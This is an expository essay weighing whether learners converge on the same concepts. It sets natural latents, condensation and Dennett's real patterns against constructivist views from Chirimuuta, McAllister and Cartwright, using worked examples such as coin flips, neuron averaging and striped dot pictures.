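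The proof is by contradiction. Suppose Alice's latent is redundant, so that $X_1$ and $X_2$ each determine its value, and suppose some value of Bob's latent is compatible with two values of hers. Given Bob's value, $X_1$ and $X_2$ are independent, so sometimes $X_1$ would give one of Alice's values while $X_2$ gave the other. This is impossible, because both parts must always give the same value. Bob's latent therefore determines hers. Redundancy is also necessary. Bob may use the whole of $X_1$ as his latent, since $X_1$ trivially accounts for whatever it shares with $X_2$. Alice's latent must be a function of Bob's even then, so $X_1$ alone must determine it. The same argument works for $X_2$.

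Bob's latent may contain a lot of detail that Alice's lacks. But if his is also natural, each latent determines the other, so they are effectively the same concept.

The theorem assumes agreement on predictions and derives agreement on concepts. The greenhouse program that fits a line and the one that fits a wave predict different temperatures at an hour and a half, so the theorem doesn't apply to them there. It does apply to Alice and Bob even if they share the same false expectations, so it supports the agreement claim but not the truth claim.

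### Two thousand flips

Suppose a coin has an unknown bias, and every bias is equally likely before the first flip. Someone flips it in two batches of 1,000. Anyone who gets 700 heads in the first batch should expect about 700 in the second, so the batches are not independent. But someone who already knows that the coin lands heads 70 per cent of the time learns nothing more about the second batch from the first, so the bias satisfies mediation exactly.

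The bias satisfies redundancy only approximately. Each batch determines it to within roughly 0.03, so the two estimates will be close but seldom identical. Rounding only partly solves this. If Alice rounds finely, the two batches will often give different last digits. Coarse rounding will make them agree nearly always, but the rounded figure will omit some information that the batches share, so it will mediate less well.

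This is why the theorem's tolerance for small errors matters. Wentworth and Lorell measure these errors in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty about a single fair coin flip. Their calculation uses the median of a batch, which is cruder than the bias and amounts to whether heads or tails came up more often. Given one batch, the average uncertainty about the other batch's median is 0.058 bits, nearly all of it from coins that are close to fair. The theorem implies that someone who knows the bias has at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the median.

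Now suppose Bob has never thought about bias and instead models in detail how the metal is distributed in the coin. If his model fully explains what the two batches have in common, he can use it to work out, at least approximately, whether heads or tails will come up more often. Alice can ask him which it will be without understanding his model.

The example depends on the size of the batches. If $X_1$ and $X_2$ were single flips, redundancy would fail badly, because one flip gives very little information about the bias. Whether the same flips yield a useful natural latent therefore depends on how they are grouped.

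### How much of the world is like the coin

Wentworth and Lorell say that a natural latent does not always exist. An exact one exists only if some quantity can be computed with certainty from either of two parts of a system, and the parts are independent given that quantity. Their most convincing physical example is a gas at equilibrium in a closed container. Any chunk large enough to measure gives nearly the same temperature, and given that temperature, the molecules in one chunk provide almost no information about those in a chunk some distance away.

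The theorem is less helpful for two towns with similar weather. Suppose it rains in each on half of all days, and their weather matches on 80 per cent of days. Alice can take the first town's weather as her latent. That satisfies mediation, but someone who knows only the second town's weather still has 0.72 bits of uncertainty about the first, out of a possible 1. Bob can equally take the second town's weather as his latent. Alice and Bob agree on every prediction but explain the connection with different variables, and the theorem's error bound is too loose to guarantee them anything.

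No theorem can settle whether the world contains more cases like the gas or more cases like the pair of towns. Wentworth and Lorell think that agreement on concepts is largely the normal outcome. Babies learn new words from a handful of examples, so they must have narrowed down what a word could mean before they hear it. Neural networks seem to contain many concepts that people recognise, and different networks seem to resemble one another. These are reasons to believe that minds often converge, but weaker reasons to believe that natural latents are the cause, since similar brains or training data could also produce the resemblance.

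Wentworth and Lorell give an informal argument for that last step. Of all the latents that satisfy mediation, a natural latent contains the least information, so a system that can use only limited information to make its predictions has a reason to use it. It also contains the most information of all the redundant latents, which makes it attractive to a system that cannot rely on any single input. They suggest that the same reasoning applies to science. If an old theory correctly predicted two parts of the world, and its latents for them were natural, then any later theory that fully explains the connection between those parts must contain the old latents in some form, as general relativity reduces to Newtonian gravity under suitable conditions. Chirimuuta doubts that successive theories have something to converge on. Natural latents would give them something, but only where such latents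 exist.

### Objections to natural abstractions

When Chan, Lang and Jenner reviewed Wentworth's work in 2023, its main theorems concerned infinite limits, such as the information that survives at an unlimited distance. But some information, such as the speed of a gear, matters only to people nearby. Another reviewer of the early work made the same complaint using the example of windows: the theorem needed infinitely many variables, and there are only finitely many windows. Wentworth accepted the criticism. The 2025 theorem largely answers it, since it applies to as few as two observations and includes error bounds. In a post accompanying *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell called their previous version "mediocre", mainly because it used a looser kind of latent that gave less satisfying guarantees.

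A different criticism from Chan, Lang and Jenner also applies to the new theorem. Information theory ignores the difficulty of computation, and some scrambling functions are easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. If Bob's latent were a scrambled version of Alice's, hers would be a function of his, as the theorem requires, but nobody could compute hers from his in practice. Anyone who hopes to read a machine's concepts needs a translation that can actually be computed. Wentworth agreed with this criticism too.

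Their objection about the choice of variables bears more directly on the dispute with constructivists. Suppose two particles on a line are always on the same side of zero, either both far to the left or both far to the right. The position of either particle is enough to tell which side they are on, so that information is redundant. If we instead describe the particles by their midpoint and the distance between them, the redundancy disappears because the distance doesn't indicate the side, even though the particles are the same.

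Wentworth answers that physics supplies the right way to divide things up. Influences travel locally, so it makes sense for each variable to describe one patch of space rather than a mixture of five distant patches. This answer seems good for the scrambled patches of space but weaker for the two particles, because physicists routinely describe pairs of particles by their midpoint and the distance between them. Wentworth and Lorell assume that Alice and Bob can agree on some way to break the world into parts. Their theorem shows how much further agreement follows, and a constructivist will say that the assumption already contains much of that agreement.

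The reviewer who raised the example of windows was sympathetic to the general hope. Even a superintelligence would have to use the average energy to predict the velocity of one gas particle after a long time, unless it could simulate the entire gas. There is no equally clear argument for windows. The reviewer expected that a definition loose enough to include windows would also admit many other abstractions, and that which of these a mind used would depend on its design, training and aims.

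The short essay *Abstractions are not Natural* argues for a sharper version of this thought, that when two systems share abstractions, it is almost entirely because the systems themselves are similar. They must have similar senses, since a learner with a black-and-white camera will not form the concept of blue. Their surroundings, goals, and limits on memory and computation must also be similar.

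To illustrate the role of goals, the essay describes a game on a board of 36 squares, each black or white. A player moves a cursor and can flip the colour of the square under it. One player earns points for black squares in the top half and white squares in the bottom half. Another earns points for a white outer rim and a black four-by-four block in the middle. If both have to keep their programs short, the first will probably divide the board into top and bottom and the second into rim and middle, even though they see the same board in the same way.

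A defender of the hypothesis replied in the comments that it concerns systems with fairly general abilities. People cannot see infrared or radio waves, but became capable enough to find both concepts useful. A system could in principle do without natural abstractions, but it would need enormously more computation or data. The defender agreed that the hypothesis would be false if capable, general systems with different goals failed to converge. Another commenter suggested putting both players on one board. Each would have to predict the other's moves, and so would have reason to learn how the other divides the board.

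The first of these replies is reasonable as long as someone can say how general a system must be before its failure to converge counts against the hypothesis. Otherwise, a defender could dismiss every failure by saying the system was too narrow. The suggestion about a shared board gives constructivism some support. "Top half" becomes worth learning there because one of the players cares about it, so the natural abstraction comes from an agent's aims.

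The game does not contradict the theorem, however. If the game sets each square at random and independently of the others, no part of the board carries information about any other part. The only natural latents are then trivial ones that never vary, and the theorem gives no reason to expect the two players to share a concept. The essay is an argument against the broader hypothesis about minds. Testing that hypothesis requires experiments, which have been slow to appear. Chan, Lang and Jenner worried in 2023 that the programme had produced no major empirical test in almost two years. The programme has never employed many people, and Shallow Review's *Natural abstractions* estimated between one and ten full-time researchers.

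### Condensation

Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation is meant to give the same kind of guarantee for a whole system of concepts. Abram Demski's review *Condensation* (2025) explains it with the example of an information desk where visitors may ask several questions at once. The clerk has a set of notebooks, each labelled with the questions it helps to answer, and must fetch every notebook whose label matches a question. The aim is to organize the notebooks so that the clerk fetches as little text as possible.

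Suppose the answers to two questions take up ten pages each, and four of those pages are the same. With two separate notebooks, the clerk fetches 10 pages for one question and 20 for both. With a single combined notebook, the clerk fetches 16 pages either way. If the four shared pages go in one notebook and the rest go in two notebooks of six pages each, the clerk fetches 10 pages for one question and 16 for both. This arrangement never requires fetching more pages than the others, and it separates out what the two answers share. In Demski's example, books on fluid mechanics and population dynamics both refer the clerk to a notebook on differential equations.

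The mathematical version replaces notebooks with latent variables, and pages with entropy, the average amount of information in a variable. Eisenstat proved that if two people both organise the same material perfectly, their concepts match in the sense that each person's latent, together with all the more general latents above it, determines the corresponding bundle in the other's scheme. A weaker result covers imperfect schemes. In the coin example, the bias is at the top because it contributes to every flip, and whatever is peculiar to each flip is at the bottom.

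*A summary of condensation and its relation to natural latents* contains a proof that Wentworth and Lorell's result for two natural latents is a special case. Condensation can also handle hierarchies, such as clusters of data points that fall into larger groups. But it has similar limits, since perfect condensation is possible only if a single observation is enough to reveal every shared latent above it. One coin flip, for example, does not reveal the coin's bias. The procedure also starts from a given set of variables. Demski prefers to think of these as questions that interest us, because dividing observations into variables "is already putting a conceptual frame on them". Two clerks may well organise their notebooks alike if they expect the same questions, but the theorem does not cover clerks who expect different ones.

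## The view that inquiry partly makes the patterns it finds

Demski's clerks will reliably organise their notebooks alike only if they expect the same questions, and scientists often ask different ones. In *The Brain Abstracted* (2024), Chirimuuta gives the example of the hippocampus, a part of the brain involved in memory. A neurobiologist who wants to treat memory loss and an engineer who wants to build an artificial agent will produce theories of it that do not match. She thinks good evidence can support both theories and that neither is the absolute truth about the hippocampus.

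A platonist could answer that the two theories are unfinished and will eventually merge. Chirimuuta doubts this because the brain is so complicated. It has around 85 billion neurons, no two identical, and each neuron in the cortex connects to about 10,000 others. Biologists who expected each connection to need only a handful of proteins have found two or three thousand. The brain also never returns to exactly the same state. Any theory that a person can follow must omit nearly all of this, and there are many ways to choose what to omit.

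Galileo and the physicist Pierre Duhem suggest different reasons why scientists look for simple theories. Galileo thought the universe was a book written in the language of mathematics, which would make a simple theory more likely to be true. Duhem thought scientists prefer simple formulas because their minds are weak, in which case a simple theory may only be easier to use. Chirimuuta sides with Duhem. She points out that early modern thinkers had a theological reason to agree with Galileo, since they believed God achieves the greatest effects by the simplest means. Anyone who drops the theology needs another reason. Einstein appealed to his own experience with physical problems, but scientists in other fields have had the opposite experience.

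### Air resistance and infinite populations

Abstraction omits details and idealisation introduces falsehoods, but the two are hard to separate. A model of a falling body that omits air resistance also misrepresents the fall. Chirimuuta distinguishes them by their opposites, contrasting the abstract with the concrete and the ideal with the real. Even a model that included every force would be abstract, because it reduces a particular thing to quantities. In an example she borrows from the philosopher Henri Bergson, a shepherd can tell fifty sheep apart but has to treat them as identical units to count them. An idealised pattern is more regular than the real thing it stands for, as a geometer's sphere is rounder than any ball.

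How much harm an idealisation does depends on the question. In a standard genetic model, suppose that half of all copies of a gene are one variant. In a population of 50, chance alone typically shifts that share by about 5 percentage points in a generation. In a population of 5 million, the shift is under 0.02 of a point. Treating the population as infinite sets the shift to zero. That hardly matters for a common insect, but it could badly mislead someone trying to save a rare one.

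This example need not trouble a platonist, since geneticists know roughly how large the error is and can correct it when they need to. Chirimuuta, following the philosopher Angela Potochnik, replies that scientists mostly keep their idealisations even when they know these conflict with their findings, because they prefer a model they can understand to a more accurate one they can't. In *Making Things Simple, Making Simple Things*, a post about the book, she adds that complexity usually makes things harder to control, so scientists isolate the few dependencies that help them intervene.

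### Knowledge by touch

Scientific realists hold that the best theories are roughly true accounts of a world that does not depend on anyone's theorising. Chirimuuta thinks they picture science as a mirror. Her alternative, haptic realism, models it on touch. Someone about to cut a melon taps it and turns it over to find out how hard it is and where to cut. They learn about the melon by handling it, and their plan to cut it shapes what they learn. Chirimuuta thinks scientists learn in much the same way. She calls this view realism because it accepts a world beyond the scientist. Unlike standard realists, she denies that anyone could remove the scientist's contribution and still have knowledge of the thing by itself.

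She applies this to patterns and calls the resulting view formal idealism. Formal realists believe the structures in the best models exist independently of those models, while formal idealists believe they depend as much on scientists' efforts to impose order as on the brain. She contrasts the patterns of science with a book lying on a table in dappled light. The light that reaches the eye keeps changing, yet people see one stable book and assume, as a matter of common sense, that it was there all along. She asks readers not to assume the same about the stable patterns that scientists report.

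Researchers in a laboratory can physically change what they study. "Scientists make things simple by making simple things," Chirimuuta writes. She cites the neuroscientists Gao and Ganguli, who argue that neurons adjust to the statistics of their input, so an experimenter who shows an animal only simple images can produce simple responses. Those responses really occur, but they might not without the experiment. This is less of a problem for physicists, because the things they study are not built to adapt to their surroundings as a brain is.

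### What counts as noise

In her podcast interview, Chirimuuta argued that what scientists discard as noise depends on their purposes, and that discarding it helps to create the pattern that remains. In *The Brain Abstracted* she shows that such decisions are routine in neuroscience. Researchers present the same stimulus many times, average the responses, and classify the differences between trials as noise. Suppose a neuron fires 4, 12, 5, 11, 4 and 12 times on six showings of one picture. The average is 8, although the neuron never fired 8 times. If it fires more when the animal is alert, a researcher studying attention will report two levels of response, while a researcher studying vision will report only the average. The animal's brain may use the difference that the vision researcher averaged away.

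As with the grower and the botanist in the greenhouse, a platonist can say that both reports are true. The example shows researchers selecting patterns. For the creation of a pattern, constructivists have a better example in economics. In 1927 Eugen Slutsky took random digits from lottery draws, added them up in overlapping runs of ten, and obtained waves that looked like business cycles. The arithmetic is simple. If the original numbers are independent, two averages of $m$ numbers taken $k$ steps apart have $m-k$ numbers in common, so the correlation between them is

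$$\rho_k = 1 - \frac{k}{m} \quad \text{for } k < m.$$

With runs of ten, neighbouring averages have a correlation of 0.9, while neighbouring lottery digits have none. The smoothing produced the waves.

Slutsky's waves are a good reason to be suspicious of smoothed data, but they don't support formal idealism. Anyone who shuffles the original numbers and smooths them again will get similar waves, so a platonist would call the waves an error. Supporting formal idealism would take a case in which several legitimate ways of processing the data lead to different patterns, and no further fact decides between them.

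Chirimuuta's example is the motor cortex, a brain area that helps control movement. Some neuroscientists think individual neurons there represent particular muscle activations or features of a movement. Others do without such representations and describe the activity as a dynamical system, in which each state leads to the next. She thinks each theory makes its own justified simplifications and neither will be the final word. In his review *Mazviita Chirimuuta's The Brain Abstracted*, Burnston (2024) admires the book but objects that she treats such frameworks as simpler and more static than they are. Neuroscientists now readily describe the changing activity of whole populations of neurons as a computation that explains behaviour, so ideas that she keeps apart have begun to combine. If that continues, the motor cortex will be a weaker example of lasting disagreement than it seemed.

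### The reflex theory

Chirimuuta's most detailed case of misleading simplicity is the reflex theory, which treated all behaviour as built from automatic responses, such as the narrowing of the pupil in light. Jacques Loeb, who worked mainly on invertebrates, held that science progresses by deriving complex phenomena from simpler components. Ivan Pavlov, who worked on dogs, distinguished inborn reflexes, such as salivating at food, from conditioned ones, which a dog acquires when, for example, it repeatedly hears a metronome ticking when it is fed. In 1929 the psychologists Hull and Baernstein reported a growing belief that the conditioned reflex was the basic mechanism of all mental life. They proposed to test this idea by building a machine that worked by reflexes.

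Chirimuuta describes how much work it took to obtain simple reflexes. Physiologists studied animals without a cortex, or removed the cortex or the whole brain from dogs and cats. Pavlov left his dogs' brains intact, but footsteps, street cries and even passing shadows spoiled his experiments. He had a special laboratory built to keep them out. The researchers then assumed that the reflexes they had isolated were also present in a normal animal, beneath more complicated ones.

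Critics attacked nearly every part of this procedure. The neurologist Kurt Goldstein pointed out that even the knee-jerk varies with posture and attention. Sherrington, himself a leading reflex researcher, had reported that the patch of skin that triggers a dog's scratching changes in sensitivity from day to day. Two of Pavlov's dogs fell into a stupor after repeated conditioning and stopped responding as expected. When a reflex failed to appear, theorists often said that something had inhibited it, without independent evidence. Goldstein came to see the reflexes of surgically altered animals as effects of the injury. He also argued that nothing in the wild resembles Pavlov's exact, repeated pairings of one stimulus with another. He thought the experiments helped explain how people train animals but not how animals learn for themselves.

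By the middle of the twentieth century, neuroscientists had turned from reflex theory to a different simplification, comparing the brain to a computer. Chirimuuta (2021), in *Reflex theory, cautionary tale*, concluded that reflex theory had fallen short of its theoretical and empirical aims. In her book, she adds that it was less useful for controlling behaviour than its supporters had hoped.

The episode is good evidence against trusting a theory because it is simple, and it shows how a method can produce simplicity that people then mistake for a discovery about nature. But it supports formal idealism less strongly. The critics knew that the theory was wrong because animals outside the special conditions behaved in ways it could not explain, so nervous systems must have some organisation that theorists can get wrong. One of those critics, the philosopher Maurice Merleau-Ponty, thought that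 reflexes exist as a special kind of behaviour that appears under certain conditions, and that the mistake was to treat them as the key to all other behaviour. Part of the theory has survived, since, as Burnston notes, researchers in reinforcement learning have taken up ideas from the study of conditioning.

### Six measurements of lead

James McAllister reached a more radical conclusion from a simpler starting point. He was replying to James Bogen and James Woodward, who argued in *Saving the Phenomena* (1988) that scientists try to explain phenomena rather than data. Phenomena are stable features of the world that many different procedures can detect. Scientists find them using data, which are records such as thermometer readings and depend on the quirks of one instrument on one day. In Bogen and Woodward's example, a theory might explain why lead melts at about 327 degrees Celsius, but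 no theory explains why a particular thermometer showed a particular number on a particular afternoon.

McAllister's objection in *Phenomena and Patterns in Data Sets* (1997) was that any data set contains indefinitely many patterns. Suppose six measurements give 327.2, 327.8, 327.3, 327.7, 327.2 and 327.8 degrees. One can describe them as a constant 327.5 with noise of up to 0.3. One can also describe them as an alternation between 327.2 and 327.8 with noise of no more than 0.1. In general, for any function $f$ whatever, the $i$th reading is

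$$y_i = f(i) + e_i,$$

because one can define the noise $e_i$ as whatever is left over. Even a constant 500 degrees fits, if the noise averages −172.5. McAllister concluded that the data do not single out one pattern as the phenomenon. Investigators do that, when they decide how much noise to accept.

The wavy curve through the greenhouse readings illustrated a related point, but the rival curves in that example fitted the data exactly. McAllister's rival patterns need not fit well, so his argument applies equally to a few readings and to a million.

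Bogen and Woodward have a good answer for many cases, which is that a phenomenon should appear whichever procedure one uses. Suppose the experimenter used two thermometers in turn, one reading 0.3 too low and the other 0.3 too high, so that the readings alternated around 327.5. With a third, accurate thermometer, the alternation disappears and 327.5 remains, without anyone having to stipulate that result. The "constant 500 degrees" is an even worse candidate for a phenomenon, because it treats all the information in the readings as noise.

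Inquirers still have some choice about which pattern to treat as the phenomenon. A thermometer manufacturer would regard the alternation as the finding and the melting point of lead as a convenient standard. Both patterns have causes, and which one counts as noise depends on the purpose of the inquiry. So McAllister is right that the data alone do not settle which pattern is the phenomenon, but his argument does not show that every choice is equally good.

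In *What Do Patterns in Empirical Data Tell Us about the Structure of the World?* (2011), McAllister went further. He argued that every pattern in a data set, whatever its level of noise, is evidence of a structure in the world, and that the world therefore contains all possible structures. This is an odd position for a constructivist, since it makes every one of those structures real. It also offers little to a platonist, because a learner in such a world can hardly fail to find a structure, so finding one is no achievement.

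### Laws that hold in patches

Nancy Cartwright accepts that the world has definite structure but doubts that it has the same structure throughout. In *The Dappled World* (1999) she discusses a banknote blown about a city square by the wind, an example she took from the philosopher Otto Neurath. Physicists can predict a planet's path very precisely, but they have no comparable model for the banknote. Most would say that the same laws govern the banknote and that the details are too complicated to work out. Cartwright replies that the evidence for exact laws comes from special arrangements, such as the solar system or a well-shielded experiment, in which few factors operate and nothing interferes. In her view, the laws' success in these arrangements does not justify assuming that they also cover the banknote.

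The physicist's bet still seems reasonable, since nothing about the banknote contradicts mechanics. Cartwright's picture is more persuasive outside physics, where no known laws have comparable scope. The philosopher John Dupré, for example, argues that biologists can properly sort the same organisms into species in more than one way. Cartwright's view would also limit Lin, Tegmark and Rolnick's argument for simple inductive biases, which assumes that the same law holds everywhere in an image. In a patchy world, such an assumption is safe within one patch but may fail in the next.

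Dan McQuillan applies this criticism to machine learning in *Data Science as Machinic Neoplatonism* (2018). The Neoplatonists were later followers of Plato whose ideas influenced Copernicus and Galileo. McQuillan sees their belief in a hidden mathematical order, superior to direct experience, in the way data science treats algorithms as revealing such an order. He calls this machinic because institutions act on the algorithms' predictions, often before anything has happened, and it then becomes hard to hold anyone accountable for the result.

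Acting on a prediction might create the predicted pattern. Suppose a program predicts more crime in a district because the police have recorded more arrests there. The police send extra patrols, the patrols make extra arrests, and the new records appear to confirm the prediction. The program has helped to produce the pattern it later finds. The platonist view requires a structure independent of the program, and the arrest records no longer show one. A platonist can still describe the whole loop as a definite causal process, which a better analysis might uncover. This worry applies wherever predictions affect what they are about. It hardly applies to programs that predict the forces between atoms, because the atoms do not respond to the prediction.

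### How much does the inquirer make?

Constructivists can mean two different things. The moderate claim is that the world contains many regularities and that an inquirer's choices determine which ones they find. The strong claim is that there is nothing definite to choose from until somebody inquires. The lead, the neuron and the motor cortex all fit the moderate claim. The strong claim has difficulty explaining why inquiries fail. Pavlov did not want his dogs to fall into a stupor, and it is hard to see why they did if nothing definite was there before he began.

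Chirimuuta rejects the strong claim. She says that the world is not formless, and that a system's features and the goals of research together limit which patterns scientists can establish. But she goes further than the moderate claim. She argues that the patterns in the data are only half-formed and that scientists could complete them in several ways. She therefore calls the results "ideal patterns", in contrast to Dennett's real ones, and says that the regularities simple enough for scientists to understand do not exist independently of scientific work.

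Constellations are a rough analogy. The stars limit which figures people can draw, but nobody supposes that the W of Cassiopeia was in the sky before anyone looked for it. The analogy also suggests a reply. The stars of the W lie at very different distances and are mostly unrelated, while those of the Pleiades formed together and travel together. Both groupings simplify, but grouping the Pleiades by their position in the sky also helps people predict the stars' ages and motions, which weren't used to form the group.

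Haueis, in *Book Symposium on The Brain Abstracted*, summarises two of the objections philosophers have raised to Chirimuuta's middle position. Zoe Drayson argues that a realist can accept convoluted theories and irregular models, so long as they provide knowledge of a mind-independent world. She grants that scientists acquire knowledge by actively handling what they study, with practical goals in mind, but denies that this counts against a realist reading of that knowledge. Alexandros Constantinou and colleagues argue that if researchers really interact with brains, that interaction either depends on minds or does not, and Chirimuuta cannot stay neutral about which. They also see a tension in saying both that brains literally have neurons and that neurons are ideal patterns.

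Burnston finds a similar problem in her remarks about computers. She states flatly that the brain could not be a computer and that computers could not be conscious. He says that, by her own account, she could make these claims only from within another framework, which would simplify in its own way.

These objections don't affect the moderate claim, which the evidence supports well, but they expose a gap in the case for formal idealism. Any simple model of something as complex as the brain leaves a great deal out, but what it keeps may still be in the brain, just as the roads on a map are real even though the map omits the houses. Chirimuuta has a stronger case with idealisation than with abstraction, because an idealised model can assume something false, such as an infinite population. Even so, the effects of chance shrink steadily as real populations grow, regardless of how geneticists model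 them.

### Would success be a miracle?

Realists oppose views of this kind with a general argument that the philosopher Hilary Putnam made famous. Scientific theories predict events very accurately and help people build things that work. They argue that this success would be a miracle if the theories were not at least roughly true.

Larry Laudan replied in *A Confutation of Convergent Realism* (1981) with a list of theories that succeeded in their day although the main things they described do not exist. Chemists explained combustion by a substance called phlogiston, and physicists explained heat by a fluid called caloric and light by waves in an invisible ether. In 1818 Augustin Fresnel submitted a version of the wave theory of light for a prize, and Siméon Poisson, one of the judges, worked out that it implied a bright spot in the middle of the shadow of a round disc. Poisson considered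 this absurd, but François Arago did the experiment and found the spot. There is no ether, so even a surprising success does not guarantee that the things a theory describes are real. Huh and colleagues compare their hypothesis about neural networks to convergent realism, the view Laudan was criticizing.

In *Structural Realism* (1989), John Worrall suggested a way to save part of the argument. Physicists abandoned the ether but kept Fresnel's equations for the light that a surface reflects and transmits, which also follow from James Clerk Maxwell's later theory of electromagnetism. Worrall's suggestion suits the platonist in the debate over learning better than it suits a traditional realist, since the platonist expects learners to recover structure. It also makes Laudan's list less worrying for that platonist, at least where the equations survived, though little of phlogiston theory survived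 in that way.

Chirimuuta objects that the argument from success assumes what it sets out to prove. Realists assume that technology can succeed only by applying truths scientists have already found. She thinks technology works when a theory achieves a good fit between a system in nature, the limits of human thought and some practical purpose. A deliberate distortion may give a better fit than an accurate description. In *Making Things Simple, Making Simple Things* she uses the success of science to argue against realism, saying that because successful science relies on idealisations everywhere, truth to things as they are in themselves cannot be the right standard for it.

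That is a plausible account of why a false model can be useful. But a model can fit a system only if the system has features for it to fit. Fresnel's equations also work for both lens makers and astronomers, and their differing purposes cannot explain this shared success. The argument from success is therefore too weak to show that successful theories are true as a whole. It better supports the narrower claim that something in nature corresponds to the parts of a theory that keep working.

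### Prediction without understanding

Neural networks offer a rough test of Duhem's idea that simple formulas suit weak minds. A network can use millions of adjustable numbers that no person could keep track of. If neat theories mainly reflect human limits, scientists who accept a less comprehensible model should often predict better. Chirimuuta reports that this has happened in neuroscience, where machine-learning models are more accurate and less idealised, but scientists cannot readily understand them. She concludes that the brain is too complex for people to understand and control it at the same time.

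In *Don't Fear the Bogeyman* (2024), Barnaby Crook and Lena Kästner dispute the conclusion. They agree that deep networks are hard to understand, but deny that a model that predicts better must therefore give less understanding. They think deep learning gives neuroscientists a new perspective on the brain, which they can combine with those they already have. For instance, a network that nobody fully understands might still help researchers work out which conditions produce brain-like responses. Burnston makes a related complaint that Chirimuuta seems simply to assume the networks are unintelligible, although researchers have tried many times to find shorter descriptions of what they do.

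Crook and Kästner's answer is compatible with much of haptic realism, since they too treat a model as one perspective among several. It is harder to reconcile with a fixed limit on what people can understand. The gain in accuracy suggests that the older models of the brain were neater partly because of the people who made them. But it does not show that the brain has no simpler organisation to find, because a large network can predict well whether it is approximating a simple rule or tracking a messy one.

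## The view that patterns are real but many

A network that predicts well has found some regularity, neat or messy. Daniel Dennett proposed a criterion for when such a regularity is real, although he was writing about belief. People predict one another by attributing beliefs and desires, yet nobody has found a belief in the brain the way anatomists find a blood vessel. *Real Patterns* (Dennett, 1991) proposes that a pattern exists in some data if the data have a description shorter than an item-by-item list, "whether or not anyone can concoct it".

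That last clause separates him from many constructivists, because it allows for patterns that no inquirer has found. Unlike the platonists, he thinks that the same data can contain several patterns and that no deeper fact makes one of them the true one.

### Counting bits in a striped picture

Dennett had a computer print ten rows of ninety dots, alternating ten black and ten white, to make a picture of black bars with random noise added. Listing the 900 dots one by one takes 900 bits. Suppose the bars and the number of wrong dots take 50 bits to describe. If nine dots are wrong, 10 bits are enough to give the position of each, so the whole description takes $50 + 90 = 140$ bits.

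With ninety wrong dots, a list of their positions would take 900 bits by itself and save nothing. But there are about $2^{418}$ ways to choose 90 dots out of 900. One can number all these possible sets of errors and send only the number of the right one:

$$50 + \log_2\binom{900}{90} \approx 50 + 418 = 468 \text{ bits}.$$

This reproduces the picture exactly and is about half as long as the raw list. When half the dots are wrong, the same method takes about 945 bits, so using the stripes no longer shortens the description. Dennett is reluctant to say there is a pattern in that case, even though the same program printed the picture.

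Someone who doesn't need an exact copy can send just the stripes and the error rate, which takes 50 bits. Ninety dots in the original don't fit the stripes, so a receiver who draws perfect stripes will get those dots wrong. Correcting them would take another 418 bits, or about 4.6 bits per error. The extra bits are worth sending if the dots encode a bank transfer, but not if they form a decorative border.

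Perfect stripes are an idealisation because they get ninety dots wrong, but they still shorten the exact description by nearly half. This partly answers Chirimuuta's objection to removing noise. Tyler Millhouse, co-editor of a new book on Dennett's idea, makes the general point in *Real Patterns in Science and Nature* (2026), an interview from the University of Arizona College of Information Science. He says that information theory can help explain how idealised models tell us about reality, although many people conclude that all models are useful fictions.

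Dennett imagines two gamblers, Jones and Brown, betting on the next dot. Suppose Jones relies on the stripes and is right two-thirds of the time. Brown has found some order in what Jones treats as noise and is right 95 per cent of the time, but his rule takes longer to calculate. At even odds, a one-dollar bet earns Jones 33 cents on average and Brown 90 cents. If Jones can place three bets in the time Brown takes to work out one, Jones earns an average of a dollar in that time, while Brown earns 90 cents.

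A platonist can accept this easily, because Brown's pattern includes Jones's. In Dennett's more radical example, two people interpret the behaviour of a woman named Ella. They agree about most of her beliefs but sometimes predict different actions. Each is right in some of these cases, and neither can find anything in the results that would improve their interpretation. Dennett thinks the two patterns could be equally real.

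Suppose the interpreters make 100 yes-or-no predictions. They agree on 60 and are right about 50 of those. They disagree on the other 40, and each is right about 20. Both score 70 out of 100, but a third person who consults both can trust them when they agree and treat the other cases as coin tosses. The interpretations therefore look more like two partial records of the same person than like rivals. This helps the platonist somewhat, although there are still two patterns.

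### Gliders and sea levels

Even someone who knew the fundamental laws perfectly would have reason to look for other patterns. In the mathematician John Conway's Game of Life, every square on a grid is either on or off. At each step, a square with exactly two of its eight neighbours on stays as it is, a square with three comes on, and any other square goes off. This rule is enough to predict every later state of the grid exactly. But a certain group of five squares, known as a glider, re-forms one square further along the diagonal every four steps. Finding where it will be after 400 steps by updating a 200 by 200 grid takes 16 million calculations, whereas someone who knows the glider's pattern can divide 400 by 4 to find that it will have moved 100 squares along the diagonal.

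The shortcut fails if something gets in the glider's way. Dennett thinks people take a similar risk, and save a similar amount of work, when they predict that someone will duck a thrown brick. The alternative would be to trace the light from the brick to the eye and the signals from the eye to the muscles.

Several patterns in one set of data can also have different causes. McAllister (2026), in *Is Any Pattern Nonreal?*, gives the example of sea-level measurements. The Earth's rotation makes the sea about twenty kilometres higher at the equator than at the poles. Uneven gravity makes it about 150 metres higher around Iceland than around Sri Lanka. Tides, currents, winds and other local causes help make it about 20 centimetres higher at the Pacific end of the Panama Canal than at the Atlantic end. The bulge at the equator is real even when an oceanographer ignores the smaller differences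 to study it.

In the striped pictures, noise hides a clean original. Dennett shows that a similar pattern can also arise without one. He began with dots that were densest around five places across the picture and thinned out gradually between them. A program then repeatedly picked three neighbouring dots in a column and gave all three the colour of the majority. This produced fairly sharp bars. A learner that describes the result as stripes has found a real pattern by Dennett's test, even though Platonists often think of noise as something that hides perfect stripes, and here there were none.

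### Which patterns are indispensable?

A great many patterns pass Dennett's test. The philosophers James Ladyman and Don Ross tightened it in *Every Thing Must Go* (2007). They required a real pattern to be projectible, which roughly means that it supports predictions beyond the data in which it was found. They also wanted to exclude redundant patterns, which one can ignore without losing any information.

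Suñé and Martínez, in *Real patterns and indispensability*, argue that Ladyman and Ross's formal definition admits redundant patterns. They imagine a file containing the same 600 megabytes of random digits twice. The repeated block is a real pattern, and so is its first third, because anyone who has that third needs only about 400 megabytes more to rebuild the file. Adding 200 megabytes of unrelated random digits to the third makes it no more useful, but the padded version still meets the definition, because nothing shorter can rebuild the whole file. Suñé and Martínez would reject any pattern if a simpler one already provides all its information about the data.

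McAllister objects that Ladyman and Ross would allow only one real pattern in any set of data. The example suggests that they would allow more, since the block and its first third both pass the original definition and the repaired one. He has a better objection to their use of current physics to decide which predictions are possible, because a test for which structures the world contains should not depend on the assumption that physicists already know some of them.

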